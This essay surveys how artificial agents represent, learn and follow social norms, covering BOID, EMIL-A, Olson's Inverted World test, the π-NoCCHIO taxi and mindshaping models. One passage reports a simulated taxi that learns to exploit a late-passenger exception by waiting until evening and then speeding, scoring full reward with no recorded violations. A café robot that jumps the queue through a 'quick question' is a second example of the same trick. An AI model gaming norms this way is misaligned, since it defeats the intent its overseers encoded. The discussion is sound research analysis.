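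Suppose the robot applies its rules in the order belief, intention, obligation, desire. It first lists buying a coffee. Because people are waiting, it then lists joining the end of the line. The second belief now applies, so the robot concludes that it will be late, which triggers the obligation to send a message. It skips the desire to go straight to the till because that contradicts joining the line. The robot queues and sends its message. If desire ranks above obligation, the robot lists going to the till before it considers the obligation to queue. It still has that obligation, but overrides it and pushes in.

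The message depends on feedback loops, which Broersen and colleagues stress. The robot feeds each conclusion back into the components, so it can work out the effects of an action before committing to it.

*A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) classifies agents by how they settle such conflicts. An agent that ranks obligation above desire is social, and one that does the reverse is selfish. Both robots above are also realistic, because they rank belief first. If desire outranked belief, a robot's wish to be served at once could lead it to conclude that nobody was waiting. Of the 24 possible rankings of the four components, six put belief first.

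Unlike the tracker that queued only to avoid complaints, the social robot would stay in line even when the barista had turned away, because nothing in its ranking depends on complaints. But it would also keep queueing in a café where everybody else had stopped, unless its designer had written an exception. It would not object to a customer who pushed in, since its obligations concern only its own conduct. And because it has only the obligations its designer programmed, it would go on standing in line by itself if the café switched to numbered tickets.

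Later designs refined how such agents choose. *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals* (Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, 2002) represents norms, obligations and desires separately and distinguishes all of them from goals. *BOID\** (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) extends the original BOID architecture to cover how an agent takes on future goals and decides which come first. An agent that operates among people also needs a way to acquire obligations that nobody programmed into it.

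### Recognising a norm as a norm

Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi, two cognitive scientists in Rome, worked on this problem from the 1990s. They held that an agent must recognise a norm as a norm before it can accept it. A newcomer who joins a queue because others do is imitating them. If she joins because a large man glares at her, she is giving in to a threat. She accepts the norm only if she believes that people in her position must queue, and makes queueing her goal for that reason.

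Conte and Andrighetto's group coined the word "immergence" for the entry of norms into minds, as a counterpart to their emergence in behaviour. *The Immergence of Norms in Agent Worlds* (Conte, Andrighetto and Campennì, 2009) accordingly defines norms as prescriptive commands that agents recognise, represent and reason about. This definition covers both laws and social norms. According to *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better* (Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte, 2013), social norms differ from laws in that they arise spontaneously, spread by word and example, and rely on mutual enforcement that is hard to predict.

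The group built these ideas into an agent architecture, EMIL-A, which has three modules.

The first is recognition. Everything the agent sees or hears is labelled by type: a behaviour, an assertion, a request, a statement of what one must or may do, or a judgment that something is right or wrong. Only the last two can start the process. Suppose a robot new to the café hears "You must join the end of the line." It stores this as a candidate and watches for support, such as people who queue or ask others to. Once the share of people complying passes a threshold, the candidate becomes a normative belief and moves into long-term memory, where the agent ranks norms by how active they seem in the group. If no support turns up within a fixed time, the agent drops the candidate.

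The second module decides whether to turn the belief into a goal. Cecconi and colleagues use a rule from Conte and Castelfranchi, under which an agent takes on somebody else's goal if it believes that achieving that goal will improve its chances of achieving one it already has. The third module puts the new goal into action, unless someone has already achieved it or it conflicts with more important goals, in which case the agent suspends it until circumstances change.

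Recognising a norm requires both words and deeds, which prevents two kinds of mistake. The robot would never mistake paying by card for a norm, however many customers did it, because nobody says that they must. It would also ignore one person who insisted that customers stand on one leg. But it would miss the Ik's norm of reciprocity, which hardly anyone openly obeyed. It might even miss the queue, because "Excuse me, there's a queue" is on its face an assertion and a frown is a behaviour, and neither can start the process.

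The second module is called "norm adoption", but its rule is less demanding than adoption in the café example. The adopter there waits her turn even when this does nothing for her, whereas an EMIL-A agent adopts a norm only if it serves a goal the agent already has. An agent whose goal is to avoid complaints is still a tracker, though it reaches the same behaviour less directly, while one whose goal is for people to be treated fairly is much closer to the adopter.

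### The three-coloured world

Many models of norms leave out this machinery. In the tradition from Lewis to the economist H. Peyton Young, agents adjust to one another until a regularity emerges, and that regularity is the only thing in the model that could be the norm. Cecconi and colleagues asked whether recognition changes the result.

In their simulation, agents move around a grid and paint the cells they stand on red, black or grey. One of their goals is to interfere as little as possible with what others have painted nearby. A red cell has an interference of 2 for every black cell in view and 0.75 for every grey one. Black is the mirror image, with 2 for every red cell and 0.75 for every grey one. Grey has only 0.75 for each cell that is red or black. If an agent sees four red cells, three black and two grey, the sums are:

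- red: 2 × 3 + 0.75 × 2 = 7.5
- black: 2 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 9.5
- grey: 0.75 × (4 + 3) = 5.25

Grey does best in mixed surroundings like these. But if all nine cells are red, another red cell causes no interference, while a grey one scores 6.75. Red can therefore sustain itself once it has spread, as driving on the right does.

The agents' second goal is to copy their neighbours. Some agents can also recognise norms. These agents exchange messages such as "You must use grey" and have a third goal, to use the colour that the most salient norm prescribes. Cecconi and colleagues varied the share of these agents and ran each condition thirty times.

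Without any norm-recognisers, every run ended in a single colour, either red, black or grey. When some agents could recognise norms, there was more grey at the end, and the number of runs that ended in two colours, one of them always grey, rose in proportion to the share of recognisers. Cecconi and colleagues conclude that imitation is enough to produce a regularity but cannot ensure a desirable one.

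Cecconi and colleagues count grey as desirable because it causes the least interference, and they acknowledge that the reason for preferring it comes from outside the model. A world in two colours is also not always an improvement. On the roads it would mean head-on collisions, and they grant that plain regularity works well in cases like that. The experiment also used only the recognition module, so agents that recognised a norm could act on it without first deciding whether to adopt it. The results therefore show that recognising norms can change what a population ends up doing, but they provide no evidence about the difference between tracking a norm and adopting it.

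### What a robot would have to represent

By the 2000s, engineers were planning robots for hospitals and homes, so where an agent's norms should come from became a practical question. In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen distinguished top-down from bottom-up design. A top-down designer gives the agent explicit norms or principles to apply, as BOID's designers did. In bottom-up design, the agent learns from examples, feedback or interaction. EMIL-A mixes the two, since its designers gave it a way to recognise norms but not the norms themselves.

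Whether a norm is programmed or learned, the designer needs to know what form it takes in someone who has it. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, complained that nobody had a good model of this even for people. Their definition resembles Bicchieri's, but it requires that enough people actually follow the norm and demand that others follow it, not just that people believe they do.

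Malle and colleagues list six properties that a robot's norms would need to share with ours. Norms can prescribe, prohibit or permit. They depend heavily on context. When people were asked which norms applied in scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the prescriptions they mentioned belonged to only one scene. Norms also differ in how widely people share them. Among the eight leading norms for a scene, agreement ranged from 94% down to 21%. Norms vary in strength, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", and English speakers largely agree on how to rank such phrases. These differences in strength help to settle conflicts, because people can break the weaker norm when every option breaks one. Finally, norms seem to form networks. Seeing a library brings to mind a core of norms that most people would name and a fringe that fewer would.

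In their notation, a norm links an action and a context to a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed. "Wait your turn" at a counter might score 0.9. They mention a proposal to use the width of a confidence interval around that number to show how widely people follow the norm. Elsewhere they rightly separate what people demand from what people do, but this proposal seems to conflate the two. If everybody demanded that people queue but few did, the interval would make the demand look uncertain when it wasn't.

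Malle and colleagues then ask how a robot could learn all this, and find problems with every kind of evidence. Explicit instruction is rare. Behaviour is plentiful, but a habit can be as common as a norm. One clue to a norm is uniformity, since people line up for ice cream in much the same way but eat it in many different ways. Another is that waiting is a burden, so people probably have some reason for it other than enjoyment. Prohibitions are harder still to learn, because somebody who obeys one usually does nothing that an observer could see. Disapproval is informative, and agents in some simulations learn norms from it, but it is scarcest in well-behaved communities, which are where one would want to train a robot. The robot could provoke disapproval by experimenting, but few people would want it to experiment on them.

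Their more basic complaint is that most learning systems of the time learned only which action was best in a situation, not norms. Such a system cannot distinguish whether an action is best because of a norm, a desire or the shape of the human body. A system that observed a classroom and treated the classroom's norms as applying to everyone would classify the teacher as repeatedly breaking them.

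Malle and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid, a term from an earlier paper by Allen and others. Designers would give the robot a starting set of norms for its role, and it would add to them and correct them by watching, listening and asking. Companies that train language models on written principles combine given and learned norms similarly. Malle and colleagues recognise that some people would try to corrupt such a robot, as had already happened to the chatbot Tay. But children also learn norms from unreliable teachers, and they think we can trust communities to make up for the bad ones.

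### Tay and the Inverted World

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from the people who talked to it, on Twitter. Many of them fed it racist and misogynistic remarks. Tay called feminism a cancer, but also said it loved feminism. Microsoft took it down within a day.

The computer scientist Taylor Olson argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (2022) that any agent that learns its norms purely bottom-up has the same underlying problem as Tay, even if it behaves well, because it has only been lucky in its teachers. Olson explains the reasoning in *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025) with an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. Gullible Joe believes whatever his friends say. As a joke, they tell him that the moon is made of cheese, and it turns out that it is. Joe's belief is true, but we would not say that he knew it, since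 he would have believed his friends just as readily if it had been false.

Suppose a robot has learned from people's judgments that harming others is wrong, and that this is true. Its trainers might easily have been trolls, or tired, or joking, and might have labelled harm as acceptable, in which case the robot would have believed that instead. So according to Olson, it is no better off than Joe. Joe could at least go and look at the moon, but no sensor detects wrongness. The robot can support a norm only with a more basic norm, and that one with another, until it reaches principles it did not learn from testimony. Olson uses the term "norm grounding problem" for the task of tracing a learned norm back to such principles.

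Olson acknowledges that his argument assumes there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. Readers who doubt this can still accept the more modest conclusion that a robot that only learns its norms from others will be as bad as its teachers. Olson also discusses the objection that built-in principles are just more testimony, this time from the programmer. He replies that the principles should be abstract enough to depend less on any one society's outlook. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the quality of the robot's principles still depends on who programmed it.

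Olson tested the idea with a method from developmental psychology, in which researchers ask children whether something would be all right if an authority allowed it. Children tend to say that permission would matter for breaches of convention but not for hitting someone. Olson adapted the method by training a reasoning system on an "Inverted World", in which every judgment in the data was flipped, so that people said one should hit others and eat with one's fingers. A good learner would accept the flipped norm about eating but reject the one about hitting.

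He gave one version of the system seven axioms. Six forbid harming people, lying, being unfair, breaking agreements, restricting people's freedom and keeping them from necessities, and the seventh requires helping people. The table shows how many items each version got right. An answer to a conventional item counts as right if it matches what the Inverted World's people say.

| | Moral items (of 34) | Conventional items (of 75) |
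|---|---|---|
| Without axioms | 0 | 75 |
| With axioms | 28 | 74 |

The system missed one conventional item, talking back to a teacher, which it classed as harm. It got all 27 moral prohibitions right but only one of the seven moral obligations, and the cause is logical. Hitting is a kind of harming, so a ban on harming covers hitting. But helping an injured stranger is only one way to help, so a duty to help does not entail a duty to help in that way. Olson compares this with Kant's distinction between perfect duties, which specify exactly what to do, and imperfect duties, which take judgment to apply.

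These scores partly reflect how Olson set up the test. The system consults testimony only when its axioms yield no answer, so it was bound to resist the flipped judgments wherever the axioms applied. The test therefore measured how many judgments the axioms could settle with the help of 120 facts and 20 rules that Olson had added to the system's background knowledge. Where earlier studies disagreed on whether an item was moral or conventional, he also chose the label that fitted the axioms.

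Olson describes norm adoption as turning a norm that other people have given evidence for into an attitude of one's own. His system adopts moral norms and conventions differently. It holds to its moral norms whatever anyone says, but it didn't learn them from the people around it. It does learn its conventions from others, but gives them up as soon as the evidence changes. The test has no third category for social norms such as queueing, which people learn from one another and may still defend when others start to break them.

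### The Pinocchio pipeline

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents a more recent hybrid. Leendert van der Torre, one of BOID's designers, supervised the doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg. Pinocchio is an agent that learns by reinforcement, trying out actions and coming to favor those that earn rewards. Jiminy Cricket, the puppet's conscience, is a separate program that checks whether the agent has broken a norm. Alcaraz calls the combination π-NoCCHIO.

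His main example is a self-driving taxi. The judge contains a model of each party with an interest in the taxi's conduct, here the taxi company and the police. Suppose the taxi has stopped on a city road, where stopping is forbidden. The company's model produces the argument that taxis are an exception. The police model produces the counterargument that the exception lapses when there is a parking space nearby, and there is one. Nothing counters this argument, so it defeats the exception. The ban therefore applies, and the judge sends the taxi a violation signal of −1.

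The taxi keeps two running estimates for every action in every situation, one of the reward to come and one of the violations to come. It updates both with a standard formula,

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)],

where *s* is the situation, *a* the action, *r* the signal that follows and *s*′ the next situation. The last term in *γ* adds what the agent expects from then on, slightly discounted. Alcaraz set *α*, the learning rate, to 0.05. If the taxi expected no violations and now commits one, with none to follow, its estimate moves from 0 to −0.05. Repeated violations bring it close to −1.

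After training, the estimates might look like this when a customer is standing at the roadside near a car park and the limit is 50 km/h:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The taxi first discards every action that does worse on violations than the best action, which leaves the two slower speeds. It then picks the one with the higher reward and drives to the car park at 50. Like BOID's social agent, the taxi ranks obligation before desire, but it uses learned numbers instead of written rules.

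Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each violation would be simpler, but it works only if the penalty outweighs what the agent gains by the violation. Stopping on the road earns 40 more than the best lawful action, so it would remain the better choice under any penalty below 40. If rewards have no upper limit, no penalty is always large enough. Alcaraz also offers a looser version in which the agent may accept a few extra violations for a better result. When he allowed one extra violation, the agent took a short cut across the pavement.

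He tested the agents in a small simulated town, a ten-by-ten grid, for two million training steps. In the basic version, the best possible reward without any violation was 79. The trained taxi broke no norms and earned 77, two points short because it could not tell exactly when morning would end.

### Comparing the designs

Each of these systems has strengths, but they differ in how well they explain decisions, settle conflicts between norms, cope with bad teachers and handle cases that nobody foresaw.

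BOID's designers can see which rule overrode which. Olson's system can trace a judgment back to an axiom, and it found the right axiom for 26 of the 28 moral items it judged correctly. The systems that Malle and colleagues criticised could report only that an action was best. Alcaraz's taxi falls in between. Its judge can lay out the arguments for and against applying a norm, but designers can remove the judge after training to keep the company's and the police's models private. The taxi then drives with only the numbers it learned. After an accident, investigators can reconnect the judge to find out which norms applied. That may be enough for a court, but it doesn't help a passenger who wants an explanation during the ride.

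Suppose somebody faints at the counter and a robot at the back of the queue is carrying water. BOID's ranking does not help, because the duty to queue and the duty to help are both obligations. To choose between them, its designer would also have to rank the individual rules. With Malle and colleagues' degrees of demand, the robot can break the weaker norm and go to the front. The simplest version of π-NoCCHIO counts all violations equally, so the two options tie and the taxi's method would choose the one with the higher reward. Alcaraz suggests weighting or ranking the norms, which would break the tie, though somebody then has to choose the weights.

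Agents that learn all their norms are the most exposed to bad teachers. Programmed norms protect against trolls, but not against a programmer who gets the norms wrong. They can also give attackers a new target. Alcaraz's design lets a human operator switch individual norms on or off, and he warns that an intruder could do the same. He suggests preventing the operator from changing the most sensitive norms.

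One would expect agents that learn norms to handle new ones best, and often they do. An EMIL-A robot could pick up the ticket system once somebody told it that customers must take a ticket and it saw enough of them do so. π-NoCCHIO, however, learns only how to behave under norms it already has. Nobody can give it a new norm after training, because it has no estimates for breaking that norm. The norms also need a source. Extracting them from records of behaviour is now a field of its own, called norm mining, which Alcaraz reviews. His own algorithm finds the exceptions to a norm, but only after someone has identified the norm.

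Even a familiar norm can lead an agent to behave unexpectedly. In one version of the simulated town, the taxi lost nothing by waiting without a passenger. It was allowed to speed if its passenger was running late, and any passenger on board in the evening counted as late. So the taxi learned to wait until evening, pick up its passenger and speed. It earned the maximum reward, 140.5, and the judge recorded no violations.

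Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz describe the underlying difficulty in *Understanding the Spirit of a Norm* (2023). They argue that a rigid reading of a norm often misses its point, and that a robot needs common-sense inference, not just learning from rewards, to capture that point. A human driver told that speeding was acceptable for late passengers would understand that this excluded passengers he had made late on purpose.

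A designer could add a rule against that trick, but would have to foresee others too. For example, a café robot might know that people with a quick question may go to the front of the queue, so it could ask a question and then order a coffee. Alcaraz doubts that writing the rules more carefully will solve the problem, and notes that programmers have often overlooked much simpler flaws, such as numbers too large for the memory set aside for them.

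## Norms as forces that change preferences

A newcomer to Britain may at first join queues only because people glare at him when he doesn't. Ten years later he may want people to queue, and glare at those who don't. The agents described so far don't change what they want in this way. Alcaraz's taxi learns which actions break a norm, but its rewards stay as he set them, and a BOID robot keeps the desires its designer wrote. Don Ross and two colleagues have worked on a mathematical model of how people change one another's preferences, based on an idea from the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki.

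### Mindshaping

Zawidzki's *Mindshaping* (2013) proposes that humans cooperate so well with strangers because of mindshaping, the process by which people make one another's beliefs and preferences more alike, and so easier to predict. The usual explanation is that we are good at mindreading, or inferring what other people believe and want. Huebner's review of the book traces the term "mindshaping" to the philosopher Matteo Mameli, who used it for expectations that bring about what people expect. For example, adults with fixed ideas about girls' emotions may keep girls away from "boys' toys". The girls then have different experiences from boys, and may come to behave as the adults expected.

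Zawidzki (2026) explains in *What Is Mindshaping?* that mindreading is difficult because behaviour depends on whole networks of beliefs and desires. The same thing can frighten one person and leave another indifferent because they know different things about it. Any amount of observed behaviour therefore fits infinitely many combinations of thoughts. A man standing two metres behind the last customer at a coffee counter may be queueing, reading the menu or avoiding someone at the till.

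Zawidzki answers that we can ignore most of the possibilities because other people grew up much as we did. Imitation, teaching, the enforcement of norms and the stories people tell about themselves have led them to notice the same facts and prefer the same outcomes as we do. People also regulate themselves to fit roles that others recognise. If everyone at the counter has learned to queue, the woman behind the man can just ask "Are you in the queue?" and get a useful answer.

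According to Zawidzki, the main challenge to this view is that shaping seems to need mindreading first, because people would have to know one another's expectations before they could meet them. His book suggests that shaping can start from a simpler ability. Infants treat hands, teddy bears and even boxes as agents that take the most efficient route to a goal. This assumption requires little computation and no theory of other minds, and it works well when the goal is obvious from the behaviour. It helps much less with something like a person's beliefs about democracy, and Zawidzki thinks shaping is needed there. Huebner thinks the core hypothesis is probably true, but finds many of the arguments hard to evaluate as causal claims about the mind. He also sees more continuity than Zawidzki does between human mindshaping and the way other animals learn from reward and punishment.

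*Modeling norm-governed communities with conditional games* (Ross, Stirling and Tummolini, 2024) connects mindshaping with a view of beliefs and desires close to Dennett's idea that they are real patterns. On this view, beliefs and desires are publicly negotiated interpretations of fairly consistent patterns in what people do and say. Suppose a customer sighs and looks at her watch. Her friend says, "You're annoyed." "No," she replies, "just late." If the friend accepts this, they have settled on an interpretation, and the exchange has done more than report an existing state, because the customer now has some reason to behave like a person who isn't annoyed.

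Ross and colleagues call this the dominant view among philosophers, though Fodor's dispute with Dennett shows that not everyone has shared it. They accept that mindreading happens. People need it when somebody may be hiding something, or when one person can express beliefs in much finer detail than the other, as with a parent and a small child. Even then, people rely on a background formed by earlier mindshaping.

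### An agent with fixed preferences

Economists usually take preferences as given and ask how people who have them will respond to incentives. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, found a simple way to include norms in this approach. They assumed that people dislike breaking norms, and that some dislike it more than others. Ross and colleagues state the idea as

*u*ᵢ(*x*) = *x* − *φ*ᵢ |*η* − *x*|,

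where *x* is the agent's material payoff, *η* (eta) is what the norm prescribes, and *φ*ᵢ (phi) is how much agent *i* cares about norms. The formula uses *x* for the action as well as the payoff, which makes sense when the action is keeping a sum of money.

Suppose a woman can divide $10 with a stranger, and the norm is to keep $5. If *φ* is how much she cares about norms, keeping everything is worth 10 − 5*φ* to her and keeping half is worth 5, so she will share if *φ* is above 1. If she had earned the $10 and the norm allowed earners to keep their money, *η*, the amount the norm lets her keep, would be 10, and she would keep it all however much she cared about norms. The change in the norm can explain her different choices without any assumption about whether she has a taste for fairness.

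The model also applies to public goods games, in which people contribute to a common fund. In the version that Ross and colleagues use, four players have $50 each and may contribute $50, $25 or nothing. Every player then receives half of the fund, whether or not they contributed. If everybody gives $50, they all end up with $100. But a player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar they give, so a selfish player gives nothing.

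The norm here is to give $25. Instead of a straight-line penalty, Ross and colleagues use one that gets steeper as the distance *z* from the norm grows:

*g*(*z*) = 50 (exp(*z*/50) − 1) / (exp(1) − 1).

Missing the norm by $25 in either direction therefore costs 18.877 × *φ*. If the other three players each give $25, the fourth player's options are worth:

| Contribution | Money | Utility if *φ* = 0.5 | Utility if *φ* = 0.8 |
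|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 87.5 | 78.1 | 72.4 |
| $25 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| $50 | 62.5 | 53.1 | 47.4 |

The player who cares less about norms keeps her money, and the one who cares more gives $25. The choice changes at *φ* = 12.5/18.877, or about 0.662, where the penalty equals the $12.50 saved by giving nothing.

The norm is also conditional. In the repeated game, the penalty applies only if the average contribution in the previous round was exactly $25. Otherwise there is no penalty, and everyone contributes nothing.

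Kimbrough and Vostroknutov tested people's sensitivity to norms with a task that involved no sharing. Participants moved a stick figure past five red traffic lights, each of which turned green after five seconds. They could walk on at any time, and every second cost them €0.08. The rule in the instructions was to wait for green. Waiting at every light cost €2 and benefited nobody, yet 62.5% of participants waited at least the full 25 seconds. When the instructions omitted this rule, 12.5% waited that long.

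Participants then played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of four. Without telling them, the researchers had grouped them by how long they had waited at the traffic lights. Groups of rule-followers and groups of rule-breakers both began by contributing 58% of their money. By the last round, the rule-followers were contributing 64% and the rule-breakers 29%. In groups that the researchers had not sorted, contributions fell from about 60% to just over 40%, and people who had waited longer did not contribute more, so the waiting task was probably not just a measure of generosity. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov think that rule-followers contribute as long as others do, so a few rule-breakers in a group can undo the cooperation.

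The sorted comparison involved only nine groups of each kind, and many of the "rule-breakers" had waited at every light. Such sorting errors would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so the large gap is impressive. The direct evidence that rule-followers responded more to what others gave was weaker and only marginally significant.

To find out what the norms were, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov asked other participants to rate how socially appropriate various actions were, and paid them for matching the most common rating. Their model does not explain where norms come from, and they left that question to future research. In *A Theory of Injunctive Norms* (2023), they later derived norms from the set of outcomes available to a group. Ross and colleagues point out that in both models each person's preferences, including *φ*, stay fixed.

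### Conditional games

Conditional game theory drops this restriction. Wynn Stirling, an electrical engineer, introduced it in 2012. According to *Mindshaping and strategic learning* (2025), its original purpose was to model distributed control in robots, in which no central computer directs them all. The theory has three stages: socialisation, diffusion and deduction.

In the first stage, agents have preferences that depend on other agents' preferences. *Game Theory, Conditional Preferences, and Social Influence* (Stirling and Felin, 2013) gives the example of an employee whose priorities depend on his manager's. If each of them has two possible actions, there are four possible outcomes. The employee can work out how he would rank these if the manager most wanted the first outcome, if she most wanted the second, and so on. He can form all four rankings without knowing what she really wants.

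Here, what the employee wants depends on what the manager wants, whereas in the conditional cooperation in Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's model, a player's choice depends on what others have done.

The next step is to draw a network with an arrow from each agent to everyone she influences. Influence may go one way, as from manager to employee, or in a loop. Suppose two customers, Anna and Ben, are deciding whether to wait their turn or push in, and each cares what the other prefers. The table gives the strength of each customer's preference for waiting, from 0 to 1, and the remainder is the strength of their preference for pushing in. The numbers are illustrative.

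| | If the other prefers waiting | If the other prefers pushing in |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Ben | 0.85 | 0.25 |

These numbers look like conditional probabilities, and the theory treats them in the same way mathematically, but they measure preference. If *a* is Anna's preference for waiting and *b* is Ben's, then

*a* = 0.90*b* + 0.40(1 − *b*) = 0.40 + 0.50*b*

*b* = 0.85*a* + 0.25(1 − *a*) = 0.25 + 0.60*a*.

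Anna and Ben now influence each other repeatedly. If Anna starts out wholly in favour of pushing in, *a* is 0 and Ben's preference for waiting is 0.25. His preference raises hers to 0.525, which raises his to 0.565 and then hers to about 0.68. Her preference eventually settles at 0.75 and his at 0.70. If she starts out wholly in favour of waiting, her preference falls to 0.825, then to 0.77, and again settles at 0.75.

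The preferences will settle if, after enough exchanges, every preference has some influence on every other. This follows from a theorem about Markov chains, which are processes whose next state depends only on the present one. The modeller can then calculate where the preferences will settle without working through each exchange.

In the deduction stage, the settled preferences become the payoffs of an ordinary game, which the modeller solves by finding its equilibria. In Anna and Ben's game, both wait. If nobody influences anybody, the first two stages change nothing and the theory reduces to standard game theory.

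Stirling and Felin say that using the mathematics of probability for preferences needs justification. When influence runs one way, they require that one could in principle have started from either person and reached the same combined result. This requirement fails if the manager would never consider the employee's opinion. In *Conditional Game Theory as a Model for Coordinated Decision Making*, Stirling and Tummolini (2018) also justify using this mathematics, but on the ground that it rules out "subjugation", in which whatever outcome an agent most prefers becomes unacceptable to the group just because she prefers it.

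The convergence theorem also makes starting preferences irrelevant. Ross and colleagues welcome this because it simplifies the calculation, but many norms and conventions depend on history, such as which side of the road people drive on. History could still matter under the theory, which allows earlier behaviour to affect the conditional preferences. Ross and colleagues deliberately left this out of the mindshaping stage of their simulation to isolate the effect of direct social influence.

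### The simulation

Ross and colleagues compared two populations of four software agents playing the public goods game described above. Each population played 100 trials of 50 rounds.

In population A, preferences stayed fixed. The first contributions were random, and each agent's *φ* came from a range centred on 0.662, so it had an even chance of being high enough for the agent to follow the norm. Cooperation rarely took hold. Of the 81 equally likely combinations of first contributions, only 19 average exactly $25, and the chance that all four agents have a high enough *φ* is one in 16. Multiplying these chances gives lasting cooperation in about one trial in 68.

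Population B played the same game, but with episodes of mindshaping at the start and in random later rounds. In these episodes, all four agents influenced one another. Each agent considered what the other three might contribute. If their contributions would add up to $75, as the norm requires, the agent multiplied its *φ* by one factor when considering a contribution of $50, by another for $25 and by a third for nothing. The agents' preferences then settled as Anna's and Ben's did, and the ordinary game resumed. The table shows how often agents followed the norm for different values of these factors.

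| Factor for $0 | Factor for $25 | Factor for $50 | A (fixed preferences) | B (mindshaping) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 105 | 147 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 152 | 368 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 194 | 392 |
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 124 | 1,568 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 164 | 2,303 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 185 | 2,598 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 126 | 4,653 |

If each agent's choice counts separately, the norm could be followed at most 20,000 times. Population B followed it more often in every row, but the increase ranged from 40% to about 37 times. With the factor for $25 at 2.5 and the other two at 0.5, population B followed the norm 392 times. Reducing the factor for giving nothing to 0.2 raised this to 2,303, while reducing the factor for giving too much instead lowered it to 368. Mindshaping had almost no effect when its influence was weak, with the factor for $25 close to 2.2.

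The direction of the result is not surprising because the factors make following the norm more attractive than the alternatives. The researchers chose these factors without using data on real people. Ross and colleagues call the simulation a formal proof of concept and say they are not offering an empirical theory of how norms change. They didn't look for a general relationship between the factors because the restrictions on them were arbitrary. The simulation does establish that one can calculate the effects of changing preferences and then analyse the result as a standard game. *Mindshaping and strategic learning* also presents the theory as a basis for laboratory experiments that could detect mindshaping and measure its effects.

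### Norms that nobody wants

The economist Timur Kuran studied norms that survive even though hardly anyone wants them. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he called the mechanism preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a preference that one doesn't privately hold. People may do this because they fear shame or the secret police. Because everyone hides their dislike of the norm, the population seems to support it. *Strategic theory of norms for empirical applications in political science* (2023), by Ross, Stirling and Tummolini, adopts Kuran's point that such norms survive by suppressing public signs of discontent. The women in Bicchieri's example, who wear a veil only because they think others approve of it, are in this position.

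Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's models can't represent these cases. Their 2015 model covers only norms that make the group better off the more people follow them. In that model, an agent also follows a norm only when doing so gives her the highest utility, counting her dislike of breaking norms. What she does therefore always matches what she wants, and she has no hidden preference to falsify.

Other models with fixed preferences do better because they add a penalty for speaking out and let people be mistaken about what others think, so an unpopular norm can be an equilibrium. Ross and colleagues accept that such models can explain why the norm lasts.

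Preference falsification may end when people discover that nearly everyone dislikes the norm and abandon it. It might also end because people come to like the norm, which fixed preferences can't explain. Someone who has praised a norm in public for twenty years, and heard everyone else praise it, may end up believing what she says. The norm then faces no hidden opposition, but an observer who recorded only behaviour would see no difference.

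This makes it harder to judge whether people are better off. If welfare means getting what one prefers, both endings improve it, one by changing behaviour and the other by changing preferences. Ross and colleagues ask readers to imagine a society in which most people are privately racist but gradually come to share the public norm against racism, a change few would regret. They also suggest that the Chinese government may have made nationalism more sincere to strengthen its authority, and they see no general reason for optimism about where such changes lead.

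The 2024 simulation does not include a Kuran case, since its norm benefits everyone, but Ross, Stirling and Tummolini simulated preference falsification in the 2023 paper. They also found that mindshaping can polarise a network, because pairs of people who grow more alike may grow further apart from other pairs.

### Responding to a norm and being changed by it

The public goods game helps separate responding to a norm from being changed by it. A player with *φ* = 0.5 keeps her money even when the others each give $25. If the rules changed so that she expected a fine for giving nothing, she might contribute, but she would stop once the fine was gone. Now suppose a few months in the group raise her *φ* to 0.8. She contributes, even though she has the same payoffs and information as at the start. One could look for such a change by giving people the traffic-light task before and after they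 join a group.

A sceptic could object that preferences don't change in conditional game theory, since Anna's numbers in the table stay the same. Perhaps she always wanted to favour waiting to the degree that Ben does, and has only found out what this implies. Stirling and Felin would answer that someone with only conditional preferences does not yet have a ranking she could act on alone, and acquires one by interacting with others. Whether this counts as a change depends partly on what happens when the others leave. If Anna stops preferring to wait once Ben is gone, the sceptic's description fits her well. If she still prefers it, the preference has become hers in a stronger sense. In the simulation, the effects of mindshaping carry over into the ordinary rounds that follow, but the modellers built this in rather than discovering it.

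Being changed by a norm is also different from adopting it. People who waited at the red lights followed a rule that brought them no benefit, which is part of adopting a norm, yet Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's model gives them fixed preferences. Conversely, the newcomer to Britain might come to prefer queuing simply because he finds it restful, without thinking that anyone else ought to queue. The *φ* in these models measures only how much an agent minds its own breaches of a norm. The models thus offer an account of how a tracker might come to care about a norm, but not of how it would come to hold others to it.

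### Mindshaping and machines

Ross and colleagues draw no conclusions about machines. They list people, human institutions and perhaps elephants or ravens as agents whose choices norms might influence. Stirling and Tummolini recommend conditional game theory for designing networks of artificial agents that influence one another. In their example, two agents approach a doorway from opposite directions and can both get through if each moves to their own right or each to their own left. They would let coordination emerge from the agents' influence on each other instead of assigning each agent a part in advance. They do not argue that such agents would adopt norms.

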